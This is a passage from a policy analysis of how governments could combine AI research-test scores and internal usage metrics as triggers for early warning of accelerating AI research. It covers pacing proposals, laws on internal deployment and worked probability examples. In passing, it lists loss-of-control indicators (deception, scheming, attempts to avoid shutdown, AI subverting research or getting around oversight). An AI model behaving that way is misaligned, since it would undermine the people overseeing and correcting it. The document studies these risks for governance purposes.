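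For an outsider, the second date column matters more than the first. METR thought Anthropic might have crossed its threshold by 15 July, so that date is treated as the event here. News that the tests were nearly saturated came more than seven months before the event, the January report on AI-written code about six months before, the 12-hour time horizon about five months before, and the fourfold staff estimate just over three months before. The figure for AI-led work came two months after the event, and METR's estimate of the slope came nearly four months after. Measured from that date, tests gave the most notice. The report on AI-written code, a usage measure, gave almost as much, but the figure for AI-led work, also a usage measure, came too late to give any.

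These lead times make the early indicators look more useful than they were, because nobody had set triggers on them. A government that had used near-saturation as a trigger would have been alerted in November 2025, but would have learned nothing more from the same tests as research continued to speed up. The share of code written by AI had a similar limit. Anthropic's figure was 70% to 90% in January and 80% in May, measured differently, which left little room for it to reflect later changes. The AI-led share came later but still had most of its range left.

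Estimates by Anthropic staff rose throughout the year, from twofold to fourfold to twelvefold, but they do not form one series. The first came from heavy users, the second from a poll of research staff, and the third from emoji votes on Slack, the company's chat system. Such estimates are appealing as a trigger because Anthropic published the first two quickly, but a government would need to know how they translate into speed before it could choose a sensible threshold. The twelvefold estimate in October coincided with a measured acceleration of about twofold.

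Anthropic's record covers one acceleration at one company, and events could happen in a different order elsewhere. Its staff both build and use Claude Code, which may have made usage rise unusually early. The trend in OpenAI's pretraining loss bent in February 2026, four months after Anthropic's index, but comparing the two companies would require OpenAI's usage figures and test results for the same months, measured in the same way. The dates when outsiders learned of each change also come from a company that volunteered its data and let METR inspect more of it.

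The record also can't provide a false-alarm rate. Anthropic's tests saturated, its staff came to rely on AI, and its research sped up, so every early indicator looks right in hindsight. To estimate that rate, a government would need records from companies where test scores and usage rose just as steeply but the pace of progress stayed the same.

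## Combining tests and usage for government early warning

A government that watches both test scores and usage figures has to decide beforehand what to do when they disagree. Most published proposals focus on what to measure, and only a few tie an action to a particular result.

### What governments would collect

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics.

| Kind | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | Scores on AI research tests; comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams; drills in which a model tries to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; gains in compute efficiency |
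| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Records of daily work | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-made work; incidents in which AI subverts research |
| Company organisation | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance; division of compute; compute's share of research spending; lists of what AI may do without approval |

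They treat the research tests and the comparisons with people as leading indicators. They acknowledge that many of the other metrics lag, and that there may be much less time to intervene by the time those look alarming. Several of the metrics track whether people can still oversee the research, rather than how fast it moves. Oversight could fail even at an ordinary pace if AI produces more work than anyone checks.

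Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps as industry-wide totals. They suggest starting with AI's part in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, how companies divide their compute, and compute's share of research spending. The division of compute is probably the most useful for early warning, because a company cannot hand research to AI without using compute to run it. Comparing that use with the compute that serves customers helps separate automation from growth, since a company that has doubled both may simply be bigger. Compute's share of research spending is harder to interpret because it also rises when chips become more expensive or a company trains a larger model.

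The workshop report by Toner and colleagues marks three of its indicators as both especially valuable and easy to collect: how long a task AI can complete, measurements of the pace of AI research, and researchers' own impressions. It also describes a ladder of research skills, from engineering through conducting experiments and proposing ideas to strategy and leadership. In January 2026, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. They suggested measuring how fast models climb the lower ones, because data on the top rungs might appear only shortly before full automation.

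The workshop also showed that people with different forecasts can interpret all such data differently. Some participants expected AI research to speed up until it produced systems far more capable than people, and others expected it to slow and level off. Each side could explain away evidence for the other, so a government that waits for them to agree may never act. When a model fails at operating a mouse and keyboard, people who expect a plateau see a basic limit, while the others blame poor software that engineers will soon fix. When AI takes over a larger share of tasks, people who expect a plateau think it is using up the easy ones, while the others see a feedback loop speeding up. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic does not settle this either, because a person can accept that progress doubled and still expect the next bottleneck to stop it.

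Toner and colleagues made no strong recommendations but listed ways to get more information. Companies could give detailed figures to the government and general ones to the public, voluntarily or under a law such as the US Defense Production Act. Some participants with government experience said that companies already shared information informally, and a strict legal duty could give company lawyers more say over what staff disclose. This is a reason to keep the list of mandatory disclosures short. By September, GovAI was asking for more: auditors inside the companies, compulsory reporting of key indicators, a limit on how fast capabilities grow, and an option to shut down high-stakes experiments.

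AISI's November primer for governments and the public covers the evidence that would help them track whether AI research is speeding up. In it, AISI warns that faster progress could outpace the ability to measure what models can do, assess the risks and test safeguards. This is a particular problem for triggers based on capability tests. METR took six months in 2026 to replace tasks that had become too short, and if progress had been twice as fast, models would have advanced twice as far in that time.

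### What governments and companies would do

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows a warning method from intelligence agencies. It distinguishes an indicator, a behaviour that would signal trouble, from an indication, which is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. The seven indicators include deception, scheming and attempts to avoid shutdown. Level 0 is normal operation, and there are five warning levels above it:

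1. Researchers have seen the behaviour only in experiments.
2. Isolated incidents occur in real use, or several research findings point to the same indicator.
3. Several incidents show a consistent pattern across different uses.
4. Incidents are widespread, three or more indicators converge in one case, or there is measurable harm or strategic concealment.
5. Control fails, corrections do not work, and harm occurs on a large scale.

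This scale measures loss of control, so a government could not use it directly as an alarm for faster research, but its design would carry over. The level rises in steps, evidence from real use counts for more than evidence from experiments, and agreement between indicators raises the level further. In a version for research speed, a high test score might justify a low level on its own and a higher one once usage confirmed it. The same institute has begun a series on recursive self-improvement. In the first piece, *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to distinguish recursive self-improvement from routine AI development and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

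Other proposals aim to slow AI development, which their supporters call pacing. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defined pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. They wrote in August 2026, a week after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on pacing. According to Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the group would reserve part of each company's compute for customers and another part for safety research done in the open. It would also restrict which model a company may use in its research and set a monthly limit on risk.

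In November, elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, compared three restrictions:

- A compute cap limits the percentage of a company's compute that goes to research on making AI more capable.
- A deployment lag of, say, six months lets the company use only models at least six months old for AI research, or models no more capable than those.
- A freeze sets a capability level above which no model may do AI research.

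They slightly preferred the cap but would combine it with a lag or freeze, since the cap slows research immediately and the others have more lasting benefits. Only the freeze needs a capability trigger, so a government could impose a cap or a lag today without knowing whether research had sped up. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, illustrate the cap with a company that spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, and think even that delay would most likely be too short.

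In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for a slowdown in September, partly because AI progress had sped up drastically since roughly the summer. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, attribute the idea of capability checkpoints to this essay. They discuss checkpoints alongside proposals to pause or add safeguards when a stated condition is met, which would make a checkpoint close to a test trigger.

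*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed on 30 November with principles for legislation and a list of voluntary steps. In one of these steps, quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), Anthropic commits to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters story cited in *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

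A waiting period would make tests more useful as an early warning, because staff may otherwise adopt a new model before evaluators can report on it. With a compulsory wait,

head start for tests = waiting period + adoption delay − time needed for testing

If researchers start using a model as soon as the wait ends, and testing takes one to two weeks from the end of training, which is METR's usual minimum, a 14-day wait leaves the government at most a week between the test result and the model's first use in research. A wait of 60 to 90 days leaves 46 to 83 days. Anthropic's voluntary period is therefore long enough for a test but leaves very little time to respond to the result.

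Häggström calls the 14-day wait inadequate. He supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the take-off of self-improvement and a far more dangerous level of capability. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total about 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

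Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction but wants AI research paused as soon as possible, followed by an attempt at an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. An early warning is of little use to someone who shares Lifland's view that the time to act has already come. Triggers matter most to a government that is unwilling to impose heavy restrictions now but might do so later.

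By early December 2026, the parts of these plans in effect were mostly voluntary. Anthropic had adopted its 14-day wait and was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI had both committed to bringing in independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Both companies also publish usage metrics, but neither has proposed values at which the metrics would trigger limits. In August, the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most capable models but did not release it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The public therefore cannot tell whether the framework includes a trigger.

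### What the law requires on internal use

Some laws already cover models that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the rules as of January 2026.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover internal use? | Yes, explicitly | Yes, explicitly, for models with a link to New York | Probably, once a company puts a system into service for its own use |
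| Regular information | Confidential quarterly summaries of risk assessments | Confidential quarterly summaries of risk assessments | A high-level safety framework; detailed model reports only for models on the market |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Companies must report serious incidents at any stage of a model's life |
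| Who decides when a model has changed enough to matter? | The company | The company | The company |

The two American laws have nearly identical rules on internal use. Large developers must describe how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. They must also review their assessments before they release a model or "use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively". A usage metric could supply a definition, for example by counting use as extensive once the model leads a tenth of the company's research.

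New York also requires large developers to register with the state, so it at least knows which companies to question. California instead protects employees who report risks and requires an anonymous channel for them. Both states receive summaries without the underlying data, and neither law provides a way to check them independently. Toner and colleagues point out that Europe's AI Act may not cover a model that a company uses only outside the EU.

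A quarterly summary is also slow for early warning. The AI-led share of Anthropic's work rose from under 1% to 26% between February and August 2026, so a state could have received only two or three reports over the whole rise, and they would have shown it only if the company chose to include the figure. The duties that Kwon and Casper describe concern risk assessments and incidents. They do not require a company to report AI's share of its research or to act when a test score passes a set value, so a government that wanted either trigger would need a new rule.

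### Three rules for two triggers

Suppose a government has both triggers and a set of safeguards that it can impose on a company. It could choose one of three rules:

- **Either:** impose the safeguards if the test trigger or the usage trigger fires.
- **Both:** impose them only if both have fired.
- **Staged:** when the test trigger fires, require closer reporting, such as weekly usage figures that an auditor checks. Impose the safeguards if usage then passes its own threshold.

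The rules differ in how they treat four imagined companies.

| Company | Either | Both | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable model, heavy use | Safeguards | Safeguards | Closer reporting, then safeguards |
| Capable model, light use | Safeguards | Nothing | Closer reporting |
| Weak model, heavy use | Safeguards | Nothing | Nothing |
| Weak model, light use | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

A company with a capable model and light use may be holding it back while checking for safety problems. The "either" rule would burden this company as much as one that had given the model to all its researchers, which would weaken the incentive to be cautious. Under the "both" rule, the government would do nothing until the company lifted its restriction, and AI's share of research might then jump within days. The staged rule suits this case best, because the government would already be receiving weekly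 figures if the share jumped.

The company with a low-scoring model and heavy use is harder to judge. Its managers may have told everyone to use AI, and the staff may be producing a lot of code that nobody needs. In that case the usage trigger is a false alarm. But the test may also have underestimated the model because the evaluators had poor tools or a small budget. The staged rule would miss an acceleration at this company. The government could fix this by ordering a more thorough test whenever usage is high and the score is low.

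The rules also differ in timing. The "either" rule takes effect on the earlier of the two alarm dates and the "both" rule on the later. For the invented company whose research doubles in speed on 1 October 2030, those dates are 1 March and 1 July. If the safeguards take six months to put in place, they are ready on 1 September under the "either" rule and on 1 January 2031 under the "both" rule, which is three months too late. With weekly reporting under the staged rule, the usage alarm would come in early June, when AI's share of the research work reaches half, but the safeguards would still be about two months late.

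The staged rule is fast enough only if the government starts preparing at the first stage. From 1 March, it could hire inspectors, draft the orders and agree on technical standards, but wait until usage confirms the test result before deciding whether to impose the orders. If the alarm were false, most of the wasted effort would be the government's, and the company would lose little beyond the cost of reporting.

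### A worked example

Suppose that a test trigger fires before 90% of real accelerations, but also fires in 40% of cases where no acceleration is coming. A usage trigger catches 70% and has a false-alarm rate of 10%. These figures are invented, since no record exists from which to estimate them. If the errors of the two triggers are independent, the "either" rule misses an acceleration only when both triggers miss it:

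accelerations caught by "either" = 1 − (0.1 × 0.3) = 97%

false alarms from "either" = 1 − (0.6 × 0.9) = 46%

The "both" rule needs both triggers to fire:

accelerations caught by "both" = 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%

false alarms from "both" = 0.4 × 0.1 = 4%

The consequences depend on how common accelerations are. Suppose a government watches ten companies for ten years, or 100 company-years, and an acceleration is coming in 20 of those company-years.

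| Rule | Caught, of 20 accelerations | False alarms, in 80 other company-years | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 18 | 32 | 36% |
| Usage alone | 14 | 8 | 64% |
| Either | 19.4 | 36.8 | 35% |
| Both | 12.6 | 3.2 | 80% |

Adding usage to tests under the "either" rule catches only 1.4 more accelerations but causes 4.8 more false alarms. The "both" rule makes alarms much more credible but misses more than a third of the accelerations.

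The staged rule would require closer reporting 50 times, in 18 company-years with an acceleration coming and 32 without. If closer reporting did not improve the usage trigger, the government would impose safeguards as rarely as under the "both" rule and miss as many accelerations. The advantage comes from the better data in those reports. If weekly, audited figures raised the usage trigger's catch rate from 70% to 90% without adding false alarms, the staged rule would lead to safeguards in 81% of accelerations (0.9 × 0.9), and its false-alarm rate would stay at 4%.

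The same numbers show how much the government should believe each combination of signals.

| Signals | Company-years with an acceleration | Company-years without | Chance of an acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fire | 12.6 | 3.2 | 80% |
| Only usage fires | 1.4 | 4.8 | 23% |
| Only the test fires | 5.4 | 28.8 | 16% |
| Neither fires | 0.6 | 43.2 | 1.4% |

With these figures, an alarm from the usage trigger alone is slightly stronger evidence of acceleration than an alarm from the tests alone. The usage trigger gives far fewer false alarms, which more than makes up for the accelerations it misses. This is another reason to order a new test when only the usage trigger fires.

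### When one company supplies both figures

The calculation assumes that if one trigger misses a coming acceleration, the other is no more likely to miss it, and that a false alarm from one does not make a false alarm from the other more likely. At the opposite extreme, the test trigger fires every time the usage trigger does, whether the alarm is real or false.

| Rule | Independent errors: caught / false alarms | Complete overlap: caught / false alarms |
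|---|---|---|
| Either | 97% / 46% | 90% / 40% |
| Both | 63% / 4% | 70% / 10% |

If the two triggers' errors overlap completely, the "either" rule performs exactly like tests alone, and the "both" rule exactly like usage alone. Compared with independent errors, the "either" rule misses 10% of accelerations instead of 3%, and the "both" rule gives two and a half times as many false alarms. A government that assumed independence would be far too confident that the "either" rule would catch accelerations and that the "both" rule would avoid false alarms.

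Real errors probably lie between these extremes, and there is reason to expect overlap when one company supplies both figures. Chan and colleagues warn that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention. The same fear would give it a reason to test its models half-heartedly. A company can also have reasons to exaggerate. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion as its November share sale approached. A company in that position benefits if investors believe that its models are strong and that its staff use them heavily.

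Tests and usage metrics can fail together even when no one is dishonest. If a company leaves a secret project out of its records, the project's model appears in neither the tests nor the usage figures. If the company's own AI grades both its research tasks and its test results, a fault in the grader affects both. Tests and usage metrics also tend to favour work that a program can check, especially coding. A model that is excellent at coding but poor at choosing experiments could therefore trigger both warnings without speeding up research much.

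The overlap would shrink if outside evaluators ran the tests with their own tools and a different organisation took the usage figures directly from the company's logs. Neither source would cover computers that the company had not disclosed. For this reason, in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) wants auditors to verify how companies divide their compute. He argues that even a ban on using new models in research depends on such audits, because a company could otherwise break the ban on computers that nobody monitors.

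Verified compute figures could provide a third trigger, which would fire when the share of compute that runs AI for the company's own research passes a stated value. Suppose this trigger catches 60% of accelerations with 10% false alarms, and its errors are independent of the other two. A rule that acts when any two of the three triggers fire would then catch 83% of accelerations with 8% false alarms, compared with 70% and 10% for usage alone. Independence is more plausible here because an auditor can check compute against electricity and chip records, but the same undisclosed computers could still keep all three triggers from firing.

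### Whether metrics can supply a line for action

Bodkin and colleagues object that metrics don't answer the most important question, "what value of metrics indicates excessive risk?" In a survey they cite, one AI researcher said that red lines lose their connection to the danger as they become more concrete. The pacing debate has a similar problem. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that no one knows what pacing means in practice and warns that policymakers will turn to a flawed version unless someone works out a better one first.

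The objection is right that no test score or share of research marks the point where danger begins. But a trigger only has to mark the point where a particular action becomes worth its cost. Let *M* be the harm from missing an acceleration that the action would have prevented, and *F* the cost of taking the action for nothing. The action is worthwhile when

chance of an acceleration > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

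If a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, the government should act when the probability exceeds 33%, which in the example happens only when both triggers fire. If a miss is four times as bad, the threshold falls to 20%, and the usage trigger alone is enough. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to 9%, and either trigger is enough. The choice between requiring both triggers and acting on either one therefore depends on how burdensome the safeguards are, so one government could reasonably use different rules for different measures.

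A government needs very little evidence to justify measures that impose little burden. If requiring basic reports unnecessarily does a hundredth as much harm as missing a real speedup in AI research, the reports are justified whenever the chance of a speedup is above about 1%. That chance is 1.4% even when neither trigger has fired, so a government that accepted these numbers would require basic reporting from every leading company all the time and keep the triggers for more burdensome steps.

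People disagree about how harmful a miss or a false alarm would be and how likely an acceleration is, so using the formula still requires judgement. But it can show where these disagreements would change the decision. Someone who expects AI progress to level off might estimate five accelerations in 100 company-years instead of 20. When both triggers fire, that person should still put the chance of an acceleration at 45%, which is enough to justify safeguards even if a miss is only twice as harmful as a false alarm. When only the test trigger fires, that person's estimate falls to about 4%, and the two sides will probably disagree about whether to act. The opposing camps that Toner and colleagues describe could therefore agree in advance on a rule for the clearest cases without settling their dispute about the future.

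Another weakness of a fixed line is that a company can stay just below it. Chan and colleagues also point out that automating one last human task, such as setting the research direction, could speed up research dramatically while barely changing the metrics. A government would therefore need to ask which tasks people still do, as well as how many.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a different kind of line, a comprehension audit, in which an independent auditor picks a piece of research and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they cannot, work on that piece stops until they can, and repeated failures block the unit's releases. There is some support for the concern that people may not understand research done with AI. By June 2026, human reviewers in a large sample of public AI projects were making 36% as many comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code as they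 had made per thousand lines of all code in early 2024. For code without detectable AI use, the figure was 46%, so AI authorship explains only part of the decline.

A comprehension audit gives a definite result, but someone still has to decide what counts as a pass, and no AI company has yet tried the method. It also measures how well researchers understand their work, which can change separately from the speed of research. Researchers might understand everything they build while research goes four times as fast, or lose track of it while the pace stays the same. Audits would therefore be a poor replacement for tests and usage figures as an early warning, but they could be one of the responses once both triggers had fired at a company. An audit could then show whether its staff still understood the research well enough to correct or stop it.
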